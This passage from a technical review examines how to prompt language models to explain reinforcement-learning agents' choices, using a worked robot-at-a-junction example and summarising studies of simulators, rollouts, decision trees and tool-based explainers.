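| Penalty for a fall | If the explainer assumes there is none, ICE is worth 9 and beats ROAD. |
| Travel cost | ROAD appears to be worth 9, which gives the right action but doubles the margin. |
| Discount factor | ROAD is worth 9 without discounting, 8 at a factor of 0.9, and 6 at a factor of 0.7, where ICE wins. |

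The answer to "Why ROAD, not WAIT?" also depends on what the robot does after waiting. The prompt therefore has to describe the robot's policy after the first action, or tell the explainer to assume the best one.

The available actions belong in the prompt too. Without them, the explainer may compare the road with a bridge that doesn't exist, or overlook the option of waiting. The closest evidence comes from a language model that played tic-tac-toe itself. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that leaving the legal moves out of the prompt lowered the trained model's average return from 0.75 to 0.45, even though the legal moves can be worked out from the board.

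It is less obvious whether the prompt should reveal what the agent did. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025), which trains a language model to explain decisions, leaves the decision out so that the explanation can't simply restate it. A contrastive question names the decision, but one can ask for the action values first and put the question in a second message. The explainer then has less opportunity to adjust its calculations in favour of the action the agent took.

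### A prompt for the junction

This prompt contains everything the explainer needs for the question about the ice:

```
A robot has chosen an action. You are not the robot. Answer the
question about its choice, using only the description below.

TASK
The robot is at a junction and has to reach a goal.
Actions available at the junction: ICE, ROAD, WAIT.
Action available on the road: DRIVE.

Place     Action  Probability  Result                  Reward
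Junction  ICE     0.9          goal, episode ends      +10
Junction  ICE     0.1          fall, episode ends      -20
Junction  ROAD    1            robot is on the road    -1
Junction  WAIT    1            robot is at junction    -1
Road      DRIVE   1            goal, episode ends      +10

Discount factor: 0.9. The first reward counts in full. A reward
one step later counts 0.9 times, two steps later 0.81 times.

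At the junction the robot took ROAD. If it had waited, it would have taken ROAD at the next step. Its choice may or may not be the best one. You have no information about how it chose.

QUESTION
Why did the robot take ROAD rather than ICE?

HOW TO ANSWER
1. Work out the expected discounted reward of ROAD and of ICE.
2. State which is higher and by how much.
3. Name the risk, cost or delay that decides the comparison.
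4. If the robot took the worse action, say so.
5. Do not claim to know what went on inside the robot.
6. If a fact you need is missing, name it and do not guess.
Finish with an explanation of at most three sentences.
```

Each possible outcome has its own row, so the fall is as easy to see as the goal. For a question about waiting, only the question and the first instruction need to change.

The line "You are not the robot" is there because some prompts blur the difference between the agent and the language model explaining it. An example in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* begins "You are an agent in a 5×5 gridworld" and asks the language model to rank the available actions. This wording is fine for testing whether the model can identify the best action, but in an explainer's prompt it encourages answers that begin "I took the road because".

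The fifth instruction limits what the answer can be. The prompt doesn't describe the robot's network or how it picks actions, so the explainer can describe the task correctly but has no basis for identifying what caused the choice.

### From the description to an answer

To answer from this prompt, the explainer has to carry out four steps.

1. Sum over the outcomes. ICE is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. An explainer that considers only the likely outcome gets 10. One that subtracts the average penalty but forgets that a fallen robot never collects the 10 gets 10 − 2 = 8, an apparent tie with the road.
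2. Discount later rewards. ROAD is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The travel cost comes immediately, so it counts in full.
3. Compare the two values. ROAD is better by 1.
4. Name the deciding term. One way to find it is to remove a term and check whether the other action wins. Without the penalty for a fall, ICE would be worth 9 and beat the road. Without the travel cost, the road would win by more. The fall is therefore what decides the comparison.

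A good answer might read: "The road is worth 8 and the ice 7. The ice is quicker and has no travel penalty, but one crossing in ten ends in a fall. On average, that risk lowers the reward more than the road's travel penalty and delay do."

An explainer can get the first three steps right and still fail at the fourth. For example, "ROAD is worth 8 and ICE is worth 7, because the road leads to the goal" gives the correct numbers but a bad reason, since the ice usually leads to the goal too.

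### Words or code

Engineers who use a model checker already have the MDP as code and could paste it into the prompt. In PRISM, a language for such models, the transitions at the junction look like this:

```
[ice]   s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
[road]  s=0 -> (s'=1);
[wait]  s=0 -> (s'=0);
[drive] s=1 -> (s'=2);
```

Here s is 0 at the junction, 1 on the road, 2 at the goal and 3 after a fall.

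In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) compared PRISM code with a plain-language description. Their agent was a simulated robot that cleans rooms and must avoid collisions and save energy. They kept the environment private so that the language model could not have seen it in training. After training a policy with deep Q-learning, they used the model checker Storm to compute the probability of each kind of failure.

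Gross and Spieker then picked out the states in which the policy's action could lead directly to a failure. For each one, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the environment, the state, the action and the result, and asked what had gone wrong. The model wrote an explanation and proposed a different action. They made the policy take the proposed actions and ran Storm again. For comparison, they tested a policy that took its own second choice in those states.

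| Failure | Original policy | Plain words | PRISM code | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging at the wrong time | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

Gross and Spieker describe the PRISM results as poor and suggest that language models were trained on less PRISM than ordinary language. But PRISM did clearly worse than ordinary language only for idling, where it made failures more likely than under the original policy. For energy, the two formats differed by only 0.016.

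The wording of the plain description mattered much more. The probability of 0.406 came from a general description used for all four kinds of failure, and it fell to 0.265 with a description written specifically for the energy problem. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* also warns that rewording the same environment can shift a model's scores, so a result from a single wording is weak evidence.

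A lower probability of failure doesn't show that the explanations were right. GPT-4 Turbo could have recommended charging the battery for a bad reason, and the robot would still have benefited. For three of the four failures, the policy's second choice, which involved no explanation, worked as well as the model's suggestions. Gross and Spieker also read the first 44 explanations of energy failures and judged that both the explanation and the proposed action were sensible in about three quarters of cases. They acknowledge that this judgement may be subjective.

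Their question, "What went wrong?", also assumes that the agent made a mistake. If only one crossing in twenty ended in a fall, ICE would be worth 8.5 and be the right choice. A robot that crossed and fell would have been unlucky, but an explainer asked what went wrong is likely to blame the decision. "Was this the best available action, and why?" allows for either a bad decision or bad luck.

GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and newer models may read PRISM without trouble. A plain-language table is still a sensible default because it can be as exact as code, and people checking the answers can read it too.

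### Probabilities or past outcomes

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the prompt can only list past outcomes, and a short list can easily point to the wrong action. If the true probability of a fall is 0.1, a list of 20 crossings has about a 39% chance of containing at most one fall. The average reward on such a list is at least 8.5, which makes the ice look better than the road. Even with 100 crossings, the chance of a misleading list is about 12%.

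Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested how the two kinds of description affect language models. They had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles, described either by their probabilities or by lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always chose the higher expected payoff. Across all conditions, the leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal chooser. For leading conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices changed much more when a list of payoffs replaced the probabilities. The conversational models' choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses.

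Some of the difference between formats may be due to chance in the lists. In an example from Ge and colleagues, a 70% chance of winning appears as 15 wins in 20. The study also used only three basic pairs of gambles, and the models chose for themselves rather than explaining someone else's choice. Even so, the study's results are a good reason to state probabilities whenever they are known, and to repeat the question with the actions in a different order.

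The junction prompt asks for a calculation, which may not help. The models were usually closer to the ideal chooser when Ge and colleagues asked for a one-sentence reason than when they asked for a brief mathematical one. Prompt writers should therefore test whether the instruction to calculate helps.

### The agent's history

A record of the robot's past actions can help the explainer work out which policy the robot follows. The explainer doesn't need to know where the robot has been to compute the value of ICE, because the state contains everything that matters for the future.

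In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied how well language models use records of an agent's behaviour. They tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on about 2,000 test points from seven simulated control tasks. The prompt described the task, states, actions, rewards, transition rules, starting position and end of the episode. It then listed the agent's most recent states, actions and rewards. The models had to predict the agent's next action, work out its previous one, judge a proposed action, or say how the state had changed or would change.

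One task was MountainCar, in which a car must back up one slope of a valley to gain enough speed to climb out the other side. The models could predict the car's next action with over 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. They did worse on tasks with more complicated states and actions, such as moving a block with a robot arm.

Including a few past steps in the prompt generally improved accuracy, but longer histories didn't improve it further and sometimes lowered it. In the four tasks for which Lu and colleagues report the best history length, GPT-4o did best with one or two past steps and GPT-3.5 with three to five. For Llama3-8B, the best length varied from 1 to 20. Numbering the steps raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the next action in MountainCar from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered some scores in other tasks.

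When Lu and colleagues removed the equations of motion from the prompt, the models became worse at predicting both the car's actions and its movements. Removing the task description lowered most scores in MountainCar and in Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-part arm, even though the numbers in the history stayed the same.

The researchers read the models' reasoning about proposed actions at 50 steps of MountainCar to see what kinds of mistakes it contained. A single answer could contain several.

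| Type of error | GPT-3.5 | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | 9 | 30 | 16 | 3 |
| Faulty logic | 5 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Misread the history | 3 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong physics | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong mathematics | 2 | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing information | 9 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

Some of these errors are easy to prevent. In MountainCar, action 0 means "accelerate to the left", but GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B sometimes took it to mean "do nothing". Names such as ICE and ROAD avoid this confusion. Llama3-8B also overlooked minus signs, in one answer reading a position of −0.5729 as 0.5729.

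The models also made mistakes when the prompt contained the right information. Several treated overshooting the goal as a risk, although the prompt specified that the episode ends as soon as the car reaches it. They seem to have relied on what is usually true of cars and hills. All four models are now old, and GPT-4o made no errors of logic or mathematics even then, so the error counts are mainly of historical interest. Better arithmetic doesn't stop a model from relying on such expectations, so it is still worth testing newer models for this.

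### Assuming that the agent chose well

Lu and colleagues suspect that language models judge an agent's actions by what an optimal agent would do, but their evidence for this is weak. A human reviewer considered 85% of GPT-4o's judgements correct, while 81% matched what the agent had done. This would fit a model that reasons about which actions are good rather than which actions this agent takes. But the order was reversed for GPT-3.5 (60% and 67%), and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

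The prompt also encouraged the models to assume optimality by calling the agent "optimally trained", but it then asked them to look for flaws in the proposed action. The study therefore can't show how strongly language models assume optimality when the prompt doesn't suggest it.

The search-and-rescue experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence of a related problem. When the next step fitted both rescue and exploration, GPT-4 explained it as an attempt to rescue people, even though the agents were exploring. The researchers addressed this by describing the policy itself in the prompt. They trained a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, to imitate the agent and included the rules that applied in the current state. GPT-4 then identified the exploration strategy in 18 of 20 ambiguous cases, up from none, though it named the agent's specific goal in only 7. The tree only approximates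 the agent, so its rules can also be wrong.

If the robot at the junction chooses badly, for instance by taking the road at a discount factor of 0.7, an explainer that assumes it chose well has to invent an advantage for the road or exaggerate the danger of the ice. The prompt therefore says that the choice may or may not be the best one. Any test of the explainer should also include cases in which the agent made the worse choice, because otherwise an explainer that always defends the agent will do well.

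### Familiar environments and long prompts

Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, found that more background in the prompt can make explanations worse. They collected 91 failures of trained agents, 47 from Frozen Lake (a grid of slippery ice with holes) and 44 from Lunar Lander. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explained each failure twice, once with a short prompt and once with a long one. The short prompt named the environment, explained the notation and showed the last two states in Frozen Lake or the last 50 steps in Lunar Lander. The long prompt added the environment's official documentation.

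GPT-5 scored the explanations on six measures, judging correctness by comparison with explanations written by a human. Explanations from short prompts scored higher on all six. The largest differences were in conciseness and in following the prompt's instructions, while correctness changed only slightly on average.

For Lunar Lander, the researchers also tried a version of the short prompt that hid which environment it was. They removed the name and reversed the order of the numbers that describe the state. The effects on correctness differed between the models:

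| Model | Adding the documentation | Hiding the environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Less correct | Less correct |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Less correct | More correct |
| Llama 3.2 | More correct | Less correct |

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 used memorised information about Lunar Lander, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the data in the prompt. That is plausible, but the test changed the name and the order of the numbers together, so either change could have caused the drop. The researchers add that the changes were modest and may not have fully disguised the environment. GPT-5 also graded its own explanations and may have scored them too highly, although one researcher read all the explanations and found the scores mostly reliable.

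These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose models did worse with less information, and with those of Gross and Spieker, whose more specific description led to safer actions. Differences in what the added text contained explain much of the conflict. The name "Frozen Lake" can replace the documentation if the model already knows the game. The sample short prompt doesn't mention that the agent can slip, but a model that recognizes the environment may know this anyway. Gross and Spieker's cleaning robot was private, so no model could have remembered it, and the description had to supply all the information about it.

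The studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues counted correct predictions, and the equations of motion are directly relevant to where a car will go next. In the study by Suntharamoorthy and colleagues, much of the loss from long prompts was in conciseness, which doesn't affect whether a prediction is correct. Together, the studies suggest including every fact used in the comparison and leaving out general documentation. For the junction, that means including the table of outcomes, the discount factor and the policy after the first action, but not a log of the robot's last 50 trips.

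If the environment is well known, it helps to change its name and at least one important number, such as the chance of slipping. An explainer that relies on memory will then give the answer for the original version, and the mistake becomes visible.

No published study appears to vary the rewards, the transition probabilities and the list of alternatives separately and measure how each affects the explanations. Lu and colleagues come closest, by removing the equations and the task description. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) varies the tone, level of detail and format of explanations of robots' task plans for different readers, but not these three parts of the prompt. The missing experiment would take little work at the junction, because including or omitting each part gives only eight prompts, and the correct response to each is easy to work out. Without the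 transition probabilities, for example, the explainer should reply that it can't tell which action is better.

### When something is hidden

Even with the whole MDP in the prompt, questions about a particular past event can be harder than they look. Suppose the one-in-ten risk at the junction arises because the ice is too thin on one day in ten. On those days it stays thin all day, and every crossing ends in a fall. If a robot crosses one morning and falls, would it have done better to wait one step and then cross?

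The robot's fall shows that the ice was thin that day, so a second attempt would have ended the same way. Waiting and then crossing was therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, hardly better than the −20 the robot received. Using the table alone, we would get −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, and the answer would seem to be yes.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in dividing a counterfactual question into three steps: infer the hidden facts from what happened, change the action, and compute the new result. The first step is unnecessary if nothing relevant is hidden. The question "why ROAD, not ICE?" doesn't need it, because the prompt contains every number and the question is only about the values at the moment of choice.

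The researchers measured how much the first step matters by testing models on short computer programs. Each program used a number that the model couldn't see. Given the program, one input and the resulting output, the model had to give the output for a different input with the same hidden number. In a second version of each problem, the prompt revealed the number. The researchers did the same with everyday word problems, for example by hiding a service fee in the cost of an office party.

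Hiding the number lowered accuracy by 25 to 40% for strong models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. For programs with loops, most models without extended reasoning scored below 10% when the number was hidden, though they could score over 70% when it was given. With the number hidden, o4-mini found the complete set of correct answers for these programs in 74% of cases, Claude 4 Sonnet in 47% and GPT-4o in 4%. Some models tried every possible value, and others got lost in unnecessary distinctions between cases. Others assumed a value, which is especially risky in an explainer because the rest of the reasoning can then look flawless.

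These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better. With any model, the person writing the prompt can often remove the difficulty. If the robot's log records how thick the ice was that morning, the prompt can include the measurement, and the explainer can then skip the hardest step.

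## Giving the model computed evidence

A language model that works from a description has to do the arithmetic as well as the explaining. Another program can do the arithmetic instead, while the language model turns the user's question into a query the program can run and puts the result into words.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a solver for planning problems. In its running example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but dinner and the match clash. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, a language model translates the question into a formal query. The solver computes which goal the parent would have to drop, and a language model words the result as "You'd need to cancel the sports match." If the solver can't handle that type of question,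 the translator returns nothing, which is safer than answering a different question. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added a component that suggests some.

Similar systems exist for trained agents and controllers. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026), a language model selects explanation tools and writes up the importance scores and if-then rules they produce. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), a language model interprets the question, and the answer lists the conditions under which the agent takes each action.

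### Answering "why not ICE?" with rollouts

A rollout is a simulated run of the agent from a chosen state. Rollouts can answer "why ROAD, not ICE?" in four steps:

1. The language model turns the question into a query: start at the junction, take ICE, then follow the robot's policy, and do the same for ROAD.
2. A simulator runs both versions many times, drawing each outcome with its proper probability.
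3. A program averages the discounted returns and counts the falls.
4. The language model receives these figures and explains the difference.

The evidence in the prompt might look like this:

```
EVIDENCE (10,000 simulated runs for each first action)
First action  Average return  Reached goal  Fell
ROAD          8.00            100%          0%
ICE           7.06            90.2%         9.8%
After the first action, the robot followed its own policy.
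```

The explainer no longer has to multiply or discount anything. It still has to recognize that the falls are what make the ice worse.

With only one rollout per action, the evidence is misleading. ROAD always returns 8, while ICE returns 10 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, so ROAD is better by 1 on average. If the simulated robot crosses the ice safely, ICE returns 2 more than ROAD, and an explainer that sticks to the evidence will conclude that the robot chose badly. If the simulated robot falls, ROAD returns 28 more, and the explainer will correctly conclude that the road was better, but it is likely to present the fall as what would have happened rather than as a one-in-ten risk.

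More rollouts help, but slowly. The average return for ICE drops below the road's return of 8 only if more than 1 in 15 simulated crossings end in a fall.

| Rollouts of ICE | Chance that ICE looks better than ROAD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 1,000 | Less than 0.1% |

The returns on the ice have a standard deviation of 9, so the average of n rollouts has a standard error of 9/√n. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is 0.28, which is small enough to detect a difference of 1.

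Some sampling error comes from luck that would have affected both actions alike. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train agents by comparing actions under the same underlying randomness, to separate an action's effect from luck. The same idea can improve rollouts for explanations. Suppose again that the ice is thin on one day in ten, and compare crossing at once with waiting one step and then crossing. If both rollouts take place on the same simulated day, waiting is worse by 2 on a normal day and better by 1 on a thin-ice day. If each rollout draws its own day, the difference can range from 29 worse to 28 better. The average difference is the same, but estimating it takes far more rollouts. Sharing the day doesn't help when comparing ROAD with ICE, because the road involves no luck.

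### Questioning a driving simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let the language model design its own experiments. Their system, AXIS, explains the behaviour of simulated cars. The model can use four commands:

- "whatif" makes a vehicle carry out a certain manoeuvre from a certain time;
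- "remove" runs the scenario without one of the vehicles;
- "add" puts in another vehicle with its own start and goal;
- "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a certain time.

In one scenario, vehicle 0 is driving in the right lane when vehicle 1 cuts in from the left and brakes to turn off. Vehicle 0 moves to the left lane, and the user asks why. The explainer first receives a record of how the vehicles moved. It might then rerun the scenario in the simulator without vehicle 1. The simulator returns the new movements, along with vehicle 0's rewards for things like reaching its goal quickly and avoiding jolts. Vehicle 0 now stays in the right lane, so the explainer provisionally explains the lane change as a response to vehicle 1. In the next round, it might put vehicle 1 back, force vehicle 0 to stay in the right lane, and find that the drive becomes slower and less safe.

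This continues for up to ten rounds or until the model replies that it has enough information. The model then writes a final explanation based on the whole record. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 attributed the lane change to vehicle 1 moving ahead and "creating space". With AXIS, it correctly explained that vehicle 0 was avoiding a conflict with vehicle 1.

The "remove" command can provide evidence about what caused the choice, because vehicle 0 decides for itself in the new simulation. The equivalent at the junction would be to make the ice safe, in a way the robot can observe, and see whether it still takes the road. Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on vehicles driven by planning algorithms, which work out a new plan for each situation, so the results may not apply to trained policies.

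AXIS also runs only one simulation per command. For the junction, each command would simulate a single crossing, with a 90% chance of no fall. Even if the explainer repeated the same crossing in all ten rounds, there would be a 35% chance that none of the simulations included a fall.

### How much the simulator helped

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on 22 questions about ten driving scenarios. In five scenarios all vehicles behaved sensibly, in two another vehicle behaved irrationally, and in three a vehicle was hidden from view. Claude 3.5 compared each explanation with an expert's description of the scenario and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict vehicle 0's goal and next manoeuvre, each from four options. For comparison, each language model also explained the scenarios without the simulator.

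| Model | Correctness without simulator | AXIS, best round | AXIS, average of rounds | Next manoeuvre without simulator | Next manoeuvre with AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 3.30 | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 3.17 | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 3.85 | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 59% | 50% |

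The main results use the best round, in which correctness rose by at least 7.7% for every model. But the researchers identified the best round by the judge's own scores for correctness and preference, so AXIS had about five attempts on average, while the model without the simulator had one. Picking the best of several attempts can raise scores even if the simulator contributes nothing. If every explanation had an even chance of scoring 3 or 4, a single attempt would average 3.5 and the best of five would average 3.97.

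Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) kept this selection rule in the later conference version and reported the same scores. The appendix to the 2025 version gives each scenario's average over all rounds, which allows a partial check. The fourth column of the table shows these averages weighted by the number of questions. The gain almost disappears for Llama and becomes a small loss for DeepSeek-R1, but it remains for the other three models. These averages probably understate what AXIS can do, since they include early rounds in which the model had little evidence. The fairest comparison would use the final explanation, since that is what a user would receive.

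The judge predicted the next manoeuvre better with AXIS explanations from two models and worse with those from the other three, though each decline amounted to only one to three of the 22 questions. With no explanation it was right 53% of the time, more often than with the AXIS explanations from DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-R1. Its predictions of the vehicle's goal improved for four models and stayed the same for DeepSeek-R1. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned so many causes that they confused the judge.

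One of the expert descriptions also contains a mistake. In the first scenario, vehicle 0 moves to the right lane to prepare for a right turn, but the description given to the judge has it moving left. A correct explanation could therefore have lost points on two of the 22 questions.

AXIS had most trouble with irrational and hidden vehicles. The language models seemed to assume that everyone obeyed the rules of the road. They never tried forcing another vehicle to behave irrationally, so the simulations could not expose that assumption as false. When a vehicle was hidden, the prompt warned of this possibility, but the models either missed the vehicle's influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden.

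### Choosing from a set of tools

TalkToAgent, the system that Kim and colleagues built for the agent controlling four water tanks, mostly relies on ready-made tools. A language model called the coordinator reads the question and picks one of three kinds:

- attribution, which uses approximate Shapley values to find the measurements that influenced the pump voltages;
- value decomposition by reward type and time step;
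- counterfactual rollouts, which simulate different voltages, a loosely described behaviour or a new control rule.

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions: 20 about attribution, 20 about value decomposition and 50 about the three types of rollout. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when the prompt included a few labelled examples, and 96.6% when it had only descriptions of the tools. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% and 85.0% respectively. GPT-4.1 also extracted details such as times and voltages correctly in every case. Most of the errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one type of rollout could have handled, so some may have been harmless. But the researchers generated the questions to fit the tools, and real users' questions will probably fit them less well.

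Some requests require new code. A user might ask what would happen if a simple on-off controller ran the pumps for a while. One language model writes the code, and the system runs it. If the code crashes, a second model uses the error message to suggest a fix to the first. If the code runs, a third model checks whether the resulting behaviour matches the request. In one case, this check rejected a simulation because a pump had not always run at full power when the water was below the level the user specified. The system gives up after ten failed attempts.

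On ten such requests, each repeated in seven trials, the debugging model reduced the numbers of attempts and failures. Without it, the system often got stuck on the same error. Code counted as successful if it ran and passed the check, so code with mistakes that the checking model missed also counted as successful.

TalkToAgent also writes code to split the reward function into types of reward. A program can test this code more strictly, without a language model, because the separate rewards must add up to the original reward at every step. At the junction, code that counted the −1 for travel twice would give a total of −2 for ROAD instead of −1, and the program would detect the error.

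Kim and colleagues assessed the final explanations only by reading examples, and judged them accurate. One of their examples shows why a systematic comparison with reference answers is needed. When the pumps adjust the water levels, a level can at first move in the wrong direction. A user asks why the agent doesn't temporarily do the opposite of its usual control to prevent this in tank 1. The researchers conclude from the simulation that the opposite control helped tank 1 at first, but worsened the same problem in tank 2 and made control worse overall. The sample answer in the supplement is only that the opposite control "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilizes both tanks. This answer correctly rejects the opposite control but leaves out the initial benefit in tank 1, which the user asked about.

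### Putting a decision path in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues train a decision tree to imitate the agent, and the tree provides evidence about the policy instead of the consequences of actions. To improve the tree, they let it act, check what the agent would have done in the states the tree reaches, and train it again. A template turns the conditions along the path from the top of the tree to the chosen action into sentences. The prompt contains these sentences, a description of the environment, and three worked examples.

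Suppose the robot at the junction can observe the probability of a fall, and the training data include junctions where it crosses the ice at a probability of 0.05 and takes the road at 0.1. A typical tree splits the data halfway between them, at 0.075. For the original junction, the path then includes the condition "the probability of a fall is above 0.075", and the explainer can answer that the robot would have crossed if the ice had been safer. If all the training data came from junctions with a probability of 0.1, the tree would have no such condition, and the explainer would have to guess the reason.

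Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations of the search-and-rescue agents by hand and found far fewer false statements when the prompt contained a decision path. Prompts with samples of the agent's past states and actions sometimes led to more false statements than prompts with no information about the agent's behaviour, where GPT-4 tended to be more cautious. The rate of false statements was not significantly correlated with how well GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action.

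A correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation is right. In one test, the agents followed a fixed route and ignored both victims and rubble. GPT-4 recognized this strategy in 80% of cases when given the decision path, 5% when given samples of past behaviour and 0% when given neither. With the samples, it still predicted the next action 65% of the time, because it detected that the agent kept moving north and south.

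One drawback of decision paths is that they contain only the conditions relevant to the current action. When a rescuing agent was about to complete its immediate goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the following action in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with the samples. Paths did not always improve explanations either. When GPT-4o ranked GPT-4's explanations of the video game Pacman for correctness, explanations written with the path came first in 32% of cases, compared with 40% for those written with no information about behaviour.

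In the study with 29 participants, people watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times higher with explanations based on the decision path than with explanations based on past behaviour, a plain list of the path's conditions, or no explanation. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about which ratio belongs to which comparison, but all three differences are statistically significant. Accuracy did not differ significantly between explanations based on the decision path and those written by a human expert, but the two led to different results in only 16 pairs of answers, too few to show that they are equally good.

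Participants' preferences were less clear. They preferred the path-based explanations to the plain list of conditions, but had no significant preference between the path-based explanations and those based on past behaviour. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that an explanation based on past behaviour didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of some other agent.

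The tree chose the same action as the agent in 83% to 100% of cases in search and rescue, but only 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, where an agent walks to an object on a grid. Zhang and colleagues' system gives an explanation only when the tree's action matches the agent's. This avoids explaining an action the agent didn't take, but leaves about a quarter of the actions in BabyAI unexplained. These may well include the unusual choices people most want to ask about.

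The same thing can happen at the junction. If the probability of a fall is 0.07, ICE is worth 7.9 and the robot takes the road. The tree splits at 0.075, so it predicts that the robot will cross, and the user gets no explanation. Even when the tree predicts the right action, it can do so using a condition that played no part in the agent's choice.

### What each method needs

| | AXIS | TalkToAgent | Decision path |
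|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Needed for every experiment | Needed for value decomposition and rollouts | Needed to improve the tree |
| Access to the agent | Its choices in new situations, or a good imitation of them | Its network for attribution, its choices for rollouts | Its choices in states the tree reaches |
| Rewards | Included in the evidence | Code for the reward function | Not needed |
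| Answer to "why not?" | Simulates the alternative | Simulates the alternative | Finds a condition that would have to change |

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as using only observed states and actions. But the training procedure needs the agent's choices in states that the tree reaches and the agent may never have visited, so a fixed log of past behaviour is not quite enough. One could train a tree on the log alone, but it would be less reliable in those states.

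The choice of method depends mainly on what is available. If the MDP is fully specified and small enough to solve, exact action values are the best evidence. If there is only a simulator, enough rollouts can take their place. A decision tree is useful when the rewards are unknown or the question is about the agent's strategy, but it can't show whether ICE would have been the better choice.

For a problem as small as the junction, a current language model can do the calculation from the description, so computed evidence adds little. It becomes useful when the task is too large to describe in a table or when the answer depends on how a trained network behaves.

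### Where errors enter

Computed evidence prevents arithmetic mistakes, but the language model may still run the wrong query. If it sends "why not ICE?" to an attribution tool, the reply can be true without answering the question. If it simulates WAIT instead of ICE, the user gets correct numbers about the wrong alternative. Such errors are hard to notice in a fluent answer, so the system should display the query with the result, for example "compared ROAD with ICE, 10,000 runs each".

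An explainer that can run several queries may also give too much weight to the latest result. In the AXIS experiments, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle it had not yet tested and based its next explanation on that result alone. Its scores mostly recovered in the following round.

Even the right alternative can lead to a wrong answer if the simulation continues with the wrong policy. TalkToAgent keeps the alternative going for a stretch of time chosen by the user and then returns control to the trained agent. For the question "why not WAIT?", the length of that stretch changes the result considerably. Waiting once and then taking the road is worth 6.2, but if the robot waits three times first, the value is

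−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 8 = 3.12

Both numbers are correct, but for different questions. Van der Waa and colleagues' method has the opposite problem. It only encourages the agent to take the user's alternative, so the agent may do something else if it expects more reward from that. The simulation is then closer to how the agent would behave, but it may no longer show what the user asked about.

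TalkToAgent also simulates the most probable course of events, an idea taken from van der Waa and colleagues. This does little harm if the water tanks behave predictably, but on the ice the simulation always leaves out the less likely fall. More rollouts therefore help only if each one draws its outcomes at random.

The explainer can also misread correct results. At the junction, it might report a 9.8% rate of falls as "the robot would have fallen", or attribute the whole difference to the length of the road. TalkToAgent's explainer interprets graphs, so it could also misread a curve. Giving it the underlying numbers as well would reduce that risk, and a program could then compare every number in the answer with the evidence.

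Finally, the tool may be wrong. Kim and colleagues found an error in their attribution code after producing one of the paper's figures. They report that correcting it slightly changed the numbers and the explanations but did not affect their main conclusions. An explainer that receives only a faulty tool's output will usually describe it as confidently as a correct result, so developers should test each tool on a problem with a known answer, such as the junction, before connecting it to a language model.

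## Checking statements about the task against an exact solution

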